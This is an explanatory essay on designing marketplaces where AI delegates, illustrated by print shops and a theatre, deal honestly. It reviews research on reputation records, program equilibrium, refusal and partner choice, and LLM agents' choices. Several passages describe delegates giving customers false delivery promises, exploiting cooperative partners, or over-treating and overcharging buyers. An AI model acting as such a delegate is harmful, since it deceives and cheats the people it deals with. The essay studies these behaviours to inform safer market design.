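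Bad records did not have a consistent effect either. After three exchanges with an exploitative partner, both kinds of model sent nothing. After ten, the unfavourable models still sent almost nothing, but the favourable ones sent $4.3. If the theatre used a delegate to choose its printer, a print shop with a perfect record might lose the order because of how the marketplace described it. A designer can test for this by showing AI choosers identical records under different labels.

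### What a record can show

A record gives the manager evidence about one particular shop. Suppose half of all shops are honest, and honest shops deliver 10 percent of orders late while dishonest ones deliver 60 percent late. After one order on time, the chance that a shop is honest rises from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69 percent. After five in a row, the chance is 98 percent. A single late order would instead lower it from 50 to 14 percent, so a manager who looks only at the latest order would reject an honest shop one time in ten.

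These figures assume that the record is genuine and that the owner has not changed the delegate since. If there is a one in five chance that the owner has replaced it with a delegate only as likely to be honest as the average shop's, the 98 percent falls to 89. The marketplace could show when a delegate's instructions or model last changed and separate the orders before that date from those after it.

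People and AI agents both behave better in some settings when others can identify them. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) tested 120 people and 120 AI agents in a video game where groups of five picked apples beside a river. The apples grew more slowly as the river became polluted, but players who cleaned it had less time to pick. Both the human groups and the AI groups cleaned more and collected more apples when players could recognise one another and see what each had contributed.

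Players in this game could not choose their partners, so competition to be chosen did not cause the improvement. Players could fine one another, and free riders may have been easier to punish when others could recognise them. McKee and colleagues had also built a concern for reputation into the AI agents. An agent that cleaned less than the group's average lost about 2.7 points for each unit of shortfall, while one that cleaned more than the average lost only about 0.18 for each extra unit. A delegate trained only to maximise profit would have no such penalty, and being visible might not change its behaviour unless visibility affected its sales.

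### One witness for each deal

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues studied agents that had no built-in concern for reputation but could choose their partners. In each round, each of 30 agents picked a partner, which could not refuse, and the two played a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 4 and its partner earned 0.

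The agents learned by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. Each one estimated its long-run earnings from every available action. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, acted at random 1 percent of the time, and adjusted its estimates slightly after each game. When choosing a partner, it could use only the last action it had recorded for each of the other agents, and when playing, only the last action it had recorded for that partner.

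In most earlier experiments of this kind, agents could see the latest action of every potential partner, and cooperation emerged. Leung and colleagues first let agents record only what others had done to them, and both players cooperated in fewer than 20 percent of games. When the chosen agent could also update its view of the agent that chose it, this rose to more than 40 percent, still far below the level with full information.

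The agents had too little information to switch partners sensibly. Each played about two games per round, so it had about two new observations to cover 29 possible partners. In practice it had fewer, because agents kept returning to partners they already knew. They chose only 1.5 different partners on average per episode (a fixed number of rounds). If a familiar partner started to defect, an agent had little idea whom to choose instead, and it could identify a defector only by becoming its victim. As the records became less reliable, most agents learned to defect.

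The researchers then added one randomly chosen observer to each game. The observer recorded what both players did and used this later when choosing partners or playing against them. This gave each agent about two extra observations per round, not limited to its usual partners. The average number of different partners per episode rose to 4.26, and eventually both players cooperated in more than 90 percent of games. With 50 agents, both players cooperated in about 85 percent of games when there was one observer and more than 90 percent when there were two.

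In a separate test, agents sometimes saw everyone's latest action and sometimes only what they had experienced themselves. Mutual cooperation reached about 85 percent even when they had the full information only 30 percent of the time. A marketplace might therefore get much of the benefit by publishing the outcomes of a random sample of orders, which would cost less and expose fewer of a theatre's dealings than publishing every order.

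The humans in Jiang's second study returned less as the game went on, but these agents learned to cooperate more, so this was escalation and not just sorting. Many learned tit-for-tat, copying whatever their partner did last. With observers, a tit-for-tat agent could punish a partner for how it had treated someone else. As these agents became more common, defectors earned less and began to cooperate. The improvement therefore came partly from partner control, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of partner choice. The agents also had only two actions, so they could not try to outdo one another in generosity.

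Visible generosity also attracted some agents seeking to exploit it. Agents that always cooperated were the most popular partners. When agents relied on direct experience alone, the average number of different agents choosing each of these cooperators reached 18 before settling at about nine. Similarly, a print shop known for never chasing unpaid invoices may attract theatres that don't pay. A marketplace that publishes how shops behave should also show shops how theatres behave.

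It is uncertain how far the result extends to delegates that run on language models. Leung's agents started with no learned behavior and needed about 17,000 episodes to settle into cooperation. Agents that explored more reached that point sooner, but their mutual cooperation then stayed below 80 percent. Language models already have learned behavior when they enter a market, and in *CoopEval* they made less use of records than of contracts or mediators.

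### Showing the delegate's rules

Whatever its record, a delegate could behave differently on the next order unless it is bound by a commitment, which is a restriction on its future actions that others can rely on. If the theatre also uses a delegate, the two delegates could also read each other's programs before they deal.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked out what this makes possible. A computer program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that another program can read and compare with itself. Suppose that the shop and the theatre each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma over the theatre's order, and that both submit this one:

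*If the other program's text is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Both programs cooperate, and each side earns 3. If the print shop's owner submits any other program, the theatre's program will defect. He then gets 1 at most, so he has no reason to change. The same is true for the theatre. Neither side needs a good reputation, a second order or a court. This stable pair of programs is called a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, because neither side gains by being the only one to cooperate.

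Requiring identical text makes the arrangement fragile. An extra space in one program would make both defect. Two software companies would also be unlikely to write the same program by chance, even if both wanted to cooperate.

A more flexible program could predict the other's choice and copy it. But if both programs do this, the shop's has to predict the theatre's choice, which depends on the theatre's prediction of the shop's choice, and so on without end. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* warns that conditional commitments can lead to this kind of circular reasoning or leave the outcome undetermined.

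A small amount of chance solves the problem in this example. Suppose each program cooperates 5 percent of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies the result. The chain of simulations then stops after 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates and all the others copy it, so both sides cooperate even if their texts differ. A program that always defects would earn 5 from such an opponent 5 percent of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, which is less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating.

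Reading the code is less useful if the delegate runs on a language model. Its behaviour depends on its instructions and on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read those numbers and predict what date it will promise. The owner could publish the instructions, which would reveal any order to promise everyone Friday. But instructions to be honest would not prove that the delegate follows them.

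The owner could instead put the delegate behind a short conventional program that checks every date the delegate offers against the press schedule and blocks any date when the press has no free time. The manager, or an expert she trusts, would have to understand only this program and check that the shop uses it. The program would not protect her against cheap ink or a false schedule, so a designer should choose rules that cover the promises customers most depend on.

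### Keeping some information private

A counterpart could use some of what a delegate knows against the delegate's owner. The print shop's delegate, for example, may know the lowest price its owner would accept. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses cases like this, in which a party may prefer to withhold information because a fully informed counterpart could offer terms only just good enough to accept. It finds that a party may end up worse off when it can voluntarily disclose evidence than when it has no way to disclose anything. Giving every shop in a marketplace a way to publish its costs could therefore harm shops that would rather keep them private.

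Suppose a set of programmes is worth 10 to the theatre and the marketplace's standard price is 6. Printing costs the shop 2 in a quiet week and 8 in a busy one. The two are equally likely, and only the shop knows which it is. In a quiet week, the sale happens and each side gains 4. In a busy week, the shop refuses, although the programmes are worth 2 more to the theatre than they cost to print. The shop could prove that its costs are high and ask for more, but a manager who knows the cost could offer exactly 8 and keep the whole gain. The shop may therefore not disclose its costs, since it would gain nothing by doing so.

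*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines a way around this for programs that can read each other. A program can disclose private information only if the other program is committed to using it in a certain way. The shop's delegate could reveal its cost only to a program bound to split the gain equally. The price would then be 6 in a quiet week, when each side gains 4, and 9 in a busy week, when each gains 1. Each side would gain 2.5 on average, compared with 2 at the standard price, and no worthwhile sale would be lost.

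DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, devices of this kind can lead to outcomes that even someone who knew everyone's private information could not improve for one side without harming the other. They also show how programs can implement the device without a mediator. The proof shows that such outcomes can be stable, but not that two delegates will reach one. If the shop's program reveals its cost only to a counterpart that accepts 40 percent of the gain, and the theatre's program requires half, the cost stays secret and the busy-week sale is lost as before. A marketplace could make this less likely by publishing a standard rule for dividing the gain that both programs can adopt.

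## Letting counterparts refuse and switch partners

Seeing how a delegate behaves helps the theatre manager only if she can act on what she sees. She may want to refuse the deal that a print shop's delegate offers, leave a shop she has used before, pick among several shops that want her order, or find another shop after turning one down. A marketplace can allow some of these without the others. If it sends her only one shop for each show, she can refuse it, but the show then opens without programmes. If it makes her sign for two years, she can pick a shop at the start but cannot leave it. If every other print shop in town is fully booked, she can leave a bad one but cannot replace it.

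Easy switching can also help cheats. *Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks* (2010) describes how cheats in large populations may escape punishment by moving from partner to partner. A print shop that cheats each theatre once isn't deterred by losing them, as long as new theatres that haven't heard about it keep arriving.

Partner choice can benefit either cooperators or defectors, depending partly on the penalties for rejected offers and for not playing, according to earlier research described in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*. A marketplace that lowers a shop's ranking each time it declines an order adds a penalty of this kind, perhaps unintentionally. In the paper's own simulations, cooperation emerged faster and more often when players could choose and refuse partners than when everyone had to play everyone else.

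### A constrained AI that erodes its own demand

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) starts from a market in which nobody can refuse, leave or choose a partner. Pairs of people meet at random and play a single prisoner's dilemma. The paper's illustration uses the same payoffs as the theatre example: 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated. Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit, b, when both sides cooperate. With b = 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by cheating a cooperator. Nobody can tell which type the other person is.

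Without AI, a conditional cooperator has to guess whether the other side will cooperate. If the other side cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 6q to her and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), so she cooperates only if q is at least 1/2. Selfish people always defect, so conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. If they make up 40 percent, everybody defects and earns 1, including the conditional cooperators.

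Suppose everyone picks an AI to act for them. One kind can only cooperate. Ao and Wu call it moral AI, meaning only that it has this constraint. The other kind leaves its user free to cooperate or defect. The two sides choose their AIs at the same time, see each other's choice and then act.

A conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI will cooperate with a constrained AI, because she knows it cannot cheat her. So the first conditional cooperator to adopt a constrained AI gets 6 when she meets another conditional cooperator and 0 when she meets a selfish person. If conditional cooperators make up a share x of the population, she averages 6x, compared with the 1 she would get by keeping an unconstrained AI. Adoption therefore starts once x is above 1/6, far below the 1/2 that cooperation needs without AI.

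Not all conditional cooperators adopt the constrained AI. If they did, only selfish people would still use the unconstrained AI, and any conditional cooperator would do better to switch back, because she would still cooperate with constrained users and would get 1 instead of 0 from selfish ones. When x is 40 percent, 70 percent of conditional cooperators use the constrained AI.

Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and go on defecting, but some of the people they meet now cooperate, and defecting against those people earns 5 instead of 1. The table gives average earnings, calculated from Ao and Wu's formulas without the extra benefit b.

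| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the constrained AI | Earnings of constrained users | Earnings of all conditional cooperators | Earnings of selfish people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.20 | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the model, the type that earns more becomes more common. The benefit b does not count as earnings, because it is satisfaction, not income. Selfish people earn more in every row except the last, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. As it falls, a constrained user meets fewer people who will cooperate with her, and the constrained AI becomes less attractive. When the share reaches one sixth, nobody uses the constrained AI, everybody defects, and the share stops falling.

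Without AI, a population that started at 40 percent would have stayed there, because everyone would have earned the same. The constrained AI brings a period of cooperation and then leaves fewer people who want to cooperate. Ao and Wu contrast this with Hendrycks's 2023 argument that unconstrained AI may win because it can behave well when useful and still take other profitable actions. In their model, people want the AI because it is constrained, and its success then enriches those who exploit it.

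Applied to printing, the model would mean that owners who prefer honest dealing gradually close down or change their minds, and that demand for honest delegates disappears. The model assumes that people's preferences follow their earnings in this way. The warning applies sooner to an owner who already watches his profits, because he could drop a constrained delegate within weeks.

Greater visibility makes the decline go further. If each side sees the other's AI with probability ρ, and ρ is above 1/3, adoption starts only when x exceeds 1/(6ρ). At ρ = 0.5 the cutoff is 1/3, so a population that starts at 40 percent stops falling at 33 percent, instead of 17 percent with full visibility. Conditional cooperators expose themselves less when others may not notice their commitment, but they also cooperate less. A constraint that occasionally fails lowers the cutoff. If it fails in a fifth of deals,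 adoption continues until x falls to 1/7, because users keep most of the benefit of being committed and can sometimes defect.

### What the right to refuse changes

Ao and Wu then let both sides decline after seeing each other's AI. If either declines, both get a payoff o and neither can look for another partner that round. If o is below 0, people would rather be cheated than go without a deal, so the right to refuse changes nothing. The interesting cases have o between 0 and 3.

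In one equilibrium, everyone uses the constrained AI delegate and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. A selfish owner who switched to an unconstrained delegate would be refused and get o instead of 3, so he keeps the constrained one. Both types therefore earn 3, and the decline stops. This equilibrium is possible even if 95 percent of people are selfish.

Refusal does not guarantee this outcome. If o is 0.5, the pattern in the table can continue unchanged, because with those adoption rates exactly one in six unconstrained users is a conditional cooperator. A conditional cooperator with a constrained AI expects 6 × 1/6 = 1 from dealing with an unconstrained user and 0.5 from declining. She therefore accepts, selfish people go on exploiting her, and nobody uses their right to refuse.

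Allowing refusal can even make conditional cooperators earn less than selfish people when both would otherwise earn the same. Suppose conditional cooperators make up 10 percent of the population. If refusal is impossible, they are too few for anyone to adopt the constrained AI, and everybody earns 1. If refusal is allowed, there is an equilibrium in which all conditional cooperators adopt it and decline everyone else. They earn 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average. Selfish people earn 0.5 when a conditional cooperator declines them and 1 when they interact with one another, which averages 0.95.

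The conditional cooperators lose here because nine out of ten of their meetings end without a deal. If they could easily look for another partner, as in McNamara and colleagues' model, they could keep looking until they found one another and earn close to 3. Ao and Wu's model doesn't allow rematching, so it understates what refusal could achieve in a market where people can search.

Selfish people do at least as well as conditional cooperators in every equilibrium, because they can always choose the same AI, accept the same partners and defect whenever they are free to. So in this model, the right to refuse can at best stop the decline in conditional cooperators, not reverse it.

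A higher payoff from no deal (o) reduces what a selfish owner loses by giving up the constrained delegate, from 2.5 when o is 0.5 to 0.2 when o is 2.8. But it also makes customers readier to decline. A conditional cooperator turns down an unconstrained AI only if she thinks its chance of cooperating is below o/6, which is one in twelve when o is 0.5 and one in three when o is 2. Both sides get the same o in the model, but a marketplace can do better by making sure that a manager who refuses a shop has other printers to turn to, while a shop that everybody refuses has no other customers.

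A high o does not rule out the bad outcomes either. At o = 2, having no deal is better than mutual defection, so unconstrained users decline one another. But an equilibrium that favours selfish people still exists whenever conditional cooperators make up more than a third of the population.

The theory does not predict which equilibrium a market will reach. A designer could try to influence the outcome by making constrained delegates refuse unconstrained ones by default and announcing this default before the market opens. An owner who expects unconstrained delegates to be refused everywhere has a reason to adopt the constraint from the start.

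Ao and Wu study imperfect visibility only where refusal is impossible, although real markets will have both imperfect visibility and refusal. As a rough calculation, suppose everyone else uses a constrained AI, declines any unconstrained AI they recognise and accepts partners whose AI they cannot see. A selfish person who switches to an unconstrained AI then gets o when others recognise it and 5 when they don't. That person gains by switching if visibility is below 44 percent at o = 0.5, or below 67 percent at o = 2. So although visibility prolongs the decline when nobody can refuse, it is necessary to deter switching once people can.

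The model also has no degrees of generosity. Once everyone has a constrained AI, no delegate can do more to stand out, so nobody can pick the better of two. The model therefore explains how refusal might set a minimum standard, but not how candidates might compete to exceed it.

### Selfish agents that learn to pick partners

In an early experiment, learning agents could choose a partner but could not refuse to play when chosen. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents to maximize only their own points. In each round, every agent saw every other agent's last action and picked one agent to play a prisoner's dilemma with. Both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

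Agents paired at random quickly learned to defect and kept defecting. Agents that could choose their partners also defected at first, because they had not yet learned how to choose and a good record brought them no benefit.

After about 2,500 episodes of training, the agents had learned to pick partners who had just cooperated and defect against them, and exploitation rose steeply. But agents that cooperated now got more games, and some of those who picked them cooperated in return. From about 5,000 episodes, agents learned to defect against partners who had defected, and exploitation became less profitable. Mutual cooperation became the most common result at around 10,000 episodes, when nine out of ten chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. After 15,000 episodes, a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents had settled on something close to tit-for-tat.

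Partner choice therefore helped exploiters before it helped cooperators. At 2,500 episodes, other agents picked cooperators far more often than they picked anyone else, yet cooperators earned about the same as the rest because so many of the agents picking them were cheats. Someone evaluating the experiment at 4,000 episodes might have concluded that reputations mainly help cheats find victims.

Since agents could not refuse, they could protect themselves only by defecting in return. This damaged their own records, which showed only their last action, not the reason for it. A tit-for-tat agent that punished a cheat looked like a cheat in the next round, so others were less likely to pick it. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and, once enough others were punishing cheats, earned the most. A right to refuse might let agents protect themselves with less damage to their records,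 provided that the marketplace doesn't record a refusal as bad conduct.

The results also depended on how often agents tried something at random. Too little experimentation kept them from reaching cooperation even with twice as much training. More experimentation moved them through the stages faster, but they cooperated less at the end.

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, attribute such results to competitive altruism. They cite the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues as confirmation that it works in learning agents, which claims more than the experiment showed. The agents changed their behaviour, which makes this escalation and not only sorting, but they could only cooperate or defect, so none could be more generous than a cooperative rival. Retaliation also accounted for much of the result. Dasgupta and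 Musolesi point out that a record of one action might let an agent cooperate once to attract a partner and then exploit it, a possibility the earlier experiment did not explore.

Their own experiment on partner choice was less encouraging. Five agents picked partners based on a public reputation score and had to stay with them for ten rounds. Cooperating raised an agent's score by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. After each game, agents could punish, which raised their own score by 2 if they punished a defector and lowered it by 3 if they punished a cooperator.

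The result depended on what agents earned by punishing. Punishing another agent always cost 10 points. In one version, an agent that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3. Agents failed to learn to punish, and no population came to cooperate, although Dasgupta and Musolesi had expected that the prospect of better partners might make up for the loss. In the other version, agents got 12 points back, for a net gain of 2, and every population came to cooperate, including those with random pairing. Letting agents pick partners then made little difference. Cooperation rose slightly when agents punished their own partners, and emerged slightly later when outsiders did the punishing.

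Several differences might explain why picking partners achieved much more in the first experiment than in the second. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents could not leave for ten rounds, so a chosen partner could defect for some time before losing anybody. Their reputation score also added up everything an agent had ever done, so recent conduct counted for less as the record grew. Training lasted 2,000 episodes, and the agents in the first experiment were still defecting at that point, though episodes in the two experiments are not directly comparable. Population size probably does not explain the difference, since Dasgupta and Musolesi found similar behaviour in larger groups.

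### When leaving makes cooperation pay

In later experiments, agents learned for themselves when to leave a partner, and Leung's work with observers showed how much agents gain from a little extra information. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives mathematically when leaving raises cooperation.

In their model, an agent gains b whenever its partner cooperates and loses a smaller amount, c, whenever it cooperates itself. (This b is unrelated to the one in Ao and Wu's model.) Two partners stay together only if both cooperated. Otherwise, each gets a new partner at random. Cooperating always loses the agent c in the current round, so it can benefit the agent only by getting it a better partner for the next round.

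Suppose half of all agents always cooperate and half never do. An agent that cooperates has a 50 percent chance of meeting a cooperator, whom it keeps as a partner. Otherwise it draws a new partner, who has a 50 percent chance of being a cooperator. Its next partner is therefore a cooperator 75 percent of the time. An agent that defects always has to draw a new partner, so its next partner is a cooperator only 50 percent of the time. With b = 10, this difference is worth 2.5. With c = 1, cooperating in both of two rounds lowers the agent's payoff by 2, so it ends up 0.5 better off than if it had defected.

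If every agent instead cooperates at random half the time, an agent gains nothing by keeping a partner who has just cooperated, because that partner is no more likely than anyone else to cooperate next time. In general, cooperating over two rounds is worthwhile if b times the variance in agents' rates of cooperation is greater than 2c. The variance is 0.25 in the first case and 0 in the second. Longer relationships make the condition easier to meet, because the agent can benefit from a good partner for more rounds.

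Russell and colleagues also prove that a population ends in universal defection if agents always stay with their partners or always switch. A marketplace that rotated theatres among print shops for fairness would force them to always switch, so no shop could keep the manager's business by treating her well. Surprisingly, a rule that keeps partners together only when both defect works as well over two rounds as one that keeps cooperators together. It ties defectors to one another, so defecting still leads to worse partners.

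Even under the rules that help, the theory predicts that cooperation will become more common on average, but not universal. This rise depends on agents differing from one another, so a designer who wants to increase cooperation by letting agents leave should avoid making all delegates alike.

### Language models that cut and form links

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) let language models change partners. Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds on a network. An agent that cooperated paid 5 cents for each neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. After each round, agents saw what a randomly selected neighbour or stranger had done, then decided whether to drop the neighbour or connect to the stranger.

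Cooperation varied widely between models. In mixed groups, agents running on Mistral cooperated in 94 to 100 percent of decisions, depending on the initial shape of the network. Agents running on Phi3 cooperated in 28 to 37 percent, and those running on Gemma3 in 44 to 81 percent. When all eight agents used the same model, groups running on a cooperative model gained connections, while groups running on Gemma3 lost some.

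The mixed groups give little sign that agents shunned defectors, although this result looks like partner choice. In one type of network, agents ended with an average of 6.5 connections out of a possible 7, which means the group had 26 of its 28 possible connections. Even if both missing connections belonged to the two Phi3 agents, those agents would still have kept 11 of their 13, despite defecting in more than two thirds of their decisions. Agents also started with about 6.25 connections each, so they had almost nobody new to pick.

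The experiment did not include a network with fixed links for comparison, so it cannot show whether letting agents cut and form links raised cooperation. It used four small, freely available models, and its results may not apply to the more capable models that run commercial delegates.

Fardnia and colleagues' agents cooperated 65 percent of the time under neutral instructions and 89 percent of the time when told to maximise their own wealth. That was close to the 93 percent rate among agents told to maximise society's wealth. In *CoopEval*'s basic games, by contrast, most models that had to maximise their own points almost always defected. The agents on the network may have understood that cooperating would preserve their connections, but the differences in models and games could also explain the contrast.

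A high rate of cooperation also does not mean that agents are responding to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) placed language models with scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a loss. No model took the profitable option of contributing nothing, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. An agent that cooperates by default may be a good partner, but not because it could lose customers. If its owner later told it to cheat, it might stop cooperating by default, and the threat of losing customers might not deter it.

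A designer can test whether a customer's freedom to leave affects a delegate's conduct by giving the delegate the same order twice, once with a customer who must stay for the season and once with a customer who can leave after the first delivery. If the delegate promises the same date both times, the freedom to leave is not affecting its conduct, although it may still affect which delegate the owner keeps.

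### How people respond when others can leave

In a prisoner's dilemma reported in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when their partners kept changing. Most of the language models in the comparison either remained highly cooperative in both conditions or cooperated more with changing partners. Phi, for instance, cooperated in 28 percent of decisions with fixed partners and 50 percent with changing ones. The people with changing partners could not choose whether to switch, so their lower cooperation fits the result that constant switching removes the reason to treat anyone well.

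Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022) studied voluntary partner switching in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*. They recruited 1,039 people online in the United States and Japan for a trust game. One player could send up to 100 points, which the experimenters tripled, and the other decided how much to return. The first player could then pay to take points away from the second. Half the participants learned in advance that after two rounds they could leave their partner and get a new one at random.

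Participants who said that people around them could easily form new relationships returned more points and spent less on punishment. The theory of partner choice predicts this, because a partner with alternatives is easier to lose. But the finding is a correlation, and these participants may have differed from the others in other ways. The comparison between countries also doesn't fit the prediction. Americans generally report more opportunities to change partners than Japanese people do, yet the Americans in the study returned less and punished more.

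The experiment's own manipulation had a weaker effect. Telling people that partners could leave did not significantly change how much they returned on average, or how much they punished. Americans who saw others as mobile did return more than other Americans, but only when the game allowed switching. So adding a way to switch printers may do little to improve a marketplace at first, because customers and owners bring expectations from outside it. The effect might also be stronger with real stakes, since the participants received a flat payment of about $3 and the experimenters asked them to imagine that their points were worth money.

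In the second round, how much participants returned depended on how their partner had treated them in the first, and their beliefs about other people's mobility no longer predicted it. Similarly, a theatre's experience with one print shop may outweigh anything it learns from the marketplace about printers in general.

Arai and colleagues also found that 38 percent of the people who could switch partners chose to. Their odds of leaving were more than four times as high if the partner had returned only 20 percent of the tripled points instead of half, and three times as high if the partner had punished them. Punishment had its clearest effect on people who had behaved fairly. Among those who had returned 40 percent, which gave their partner a profit and split the total almost equally, 73 percent wanted to leave after being punished, compared with 33 percent of those who were not punished. Among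 those who had returned too little for their partner to break even, punishment made no statistically significant difference. If print shops react the same way, a manager who withholds payment over every small delay could lose her good printers and keep the bad ones.

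## Checking what choosers reward

When customers can refuse a delegate and switch to another, delegates compete on whatever decides the customers' choice. Delegates will cut their prices if theatre managers pick the cheapest printer, and reply faster if managers pick the first to reply, but neither change makes the programmes more likely to arrive by Friday. A designer should therefore measure what choosers reward before expecting delegates to compete on trustworthiness.

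AI agents can adapt quite closely to the rule used to select them. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) built a simulated market in which language-model agents either bid for jobs or skipped a round to train. The platform ranked bids by price and by reputation, which reflected the quality of an agent's past work. Apart from some random noise, an agent's usual score was q^(1 − w) × x^(−w), where q is its reputation from 0 to 1, x is its bid as a share of the client's budget, and w is the weight on price. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered GPT-5 agents' bids from 93 to 62 percent of the budget. When reputation counted for more, the agents invested more in their skills.

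The formula also shows how much a good reputation is worth. Suppose two print shops have reputations of 0.9 and 0.6. They score the same when the first shop's price is 1.5^((1 − w)/w) times the second's. At w = 0.4, the experiment's usual setting, the first shop can charge 84 percent more and tie. At w = 0.9 it can charge only 5 percent more, so an owner who spent 20 percent more on reliability would not recover the extra cost.

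Chiu and colleagues knew the selection rule because they wrote it, but in most markets the rule is unwritten, so a designer has to infer it from what choosers do.

### Offers that arrive first

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied AI agents that shopped for customers. Each customer wanted certain dishes from a Mexican restaurant or certain jobs from a contractor, and one or two extras such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one. An order had value only if it met every requirement, and the agent's instructions were to meet them all at the lowest price.

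Some agents did this well when the experimenters handed them the three best-matching businesses. Those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. When agents had to search for themselves, raising the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better results.

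The order in which offers arrived strongly affected which one agents accepted. Agents accepted the first offer between 60 and 100 percent of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first every time in some conditions. Choices were most balanced when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent.

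Bansal and colleagues conclude that replying quickly gives a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they describe no test in which a later offer was better than an earlier one. An agent that takes the first of three equally good offers loses nothing. The losses from longer lists fit their conclusion, since an agent that contacts unsuitable businesses may get a poor offer first and accept it. But those losses could also come from agents contacting the wrong businesses to begin with.

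Even a weak preference for the first offer could hurt honest print shops. A delegate that checks the press schedule takes longer to reply than one that promises every customer Friday delivery. If the theatre's agent pays as soon as it has an acceptable offer, it never sees the honest shop's offer, however good that shop's record is.

A marketplace could hold all offers until a fixed time and deliver them together. A separate test with three identical businesses gives some reason to think this would work. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position in the search results about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, chose the third business 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors, so the marketplace should also shuffle the offers.

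### Choosing from a description

AI choosers may also respond to how a candidate is described. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a task and asked it to pick one of six partners. Every agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. They told the chooser that the candidates had the same abilities, speed and cost, and differed only in personality. Five descriptions each emphasised one trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism) and mentioned a strength and a weakness. The sixth was balanced. The researchers shuffled the names and the order.

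In 150 trials, choosers with no personality of their own picked the conscientious candidate 69 percent of the time, the open one 22 percent and the neurotic one 9 percent. They never picked the other three. The choice depended heavily on the task, with an association of 0.74 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Choosers picked the open candidate for every creative task and the conscientious one for 97 percent of planning tasks.

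Wang and colleagues then gave the choosers personalities and ran another 225 trials. If agents preferred others like themselves, delegates with similar personalities might favour one another regardless of their records. The choosers picked a partner like themselves 11 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent expected by chance and 20 percent if they had chosen as the neutral agents did. Conscientious choosers account for most of the gap, because they picked another conscientious agent only 29 percent of the time. They typically explained that they wanted someone to supply ideas or catch errors.

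No chooser picked the agreeable candidate in any of the 375 trials. That candidate was described as warm and cooperative, but also as reluctant to disagree. The result doesn't show that AI agents avoid trustworthy partners, because reluctance to disagree is a drawback in someone checking an argument, and none of the tasks gave a partner the chance to cheat. A theatre manager who wants her programmes on time might also prefer the conscientious candidate, which "reliably finishes what it starts".

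No record of behavior supported these words, which is a problem for a designer. A print shop's owner could add "disciplined and detail-focused" to his delegate's profile in a minute. If that wins orders, delegates will compete on their descriptions, and a shop will gain little from keeping its promises. The experiment used only one model and written profiles, so choosers who can see how candidates behave may give descriptions less weight.

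### Buyers who look only at the price

Buyers find it especially hard to reward honesty when the seller knows better than they do what they need. Economists call such goods and services credence goods. For example, a printer might tell the theatre manager that her artwork needs expensive corrections, and she may never find out whether it did.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated this kind of market with four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1. Each buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a major problem and was not told which. One treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only minor problems, while the other cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer that stayed out of the market got 1.6. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers chose among the sellers.

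Sellers could cheat in three ways. They could give the cheap treatment to a buyer with a major problem (under-treatment), give the expensive one to a buyer with a minor problem (over-treatment), or give the cheap treatment but charge for the expensive one (overcharging). In some markets, the experimenters ruled out overcharging by making sellers charge for the treatment they provided.

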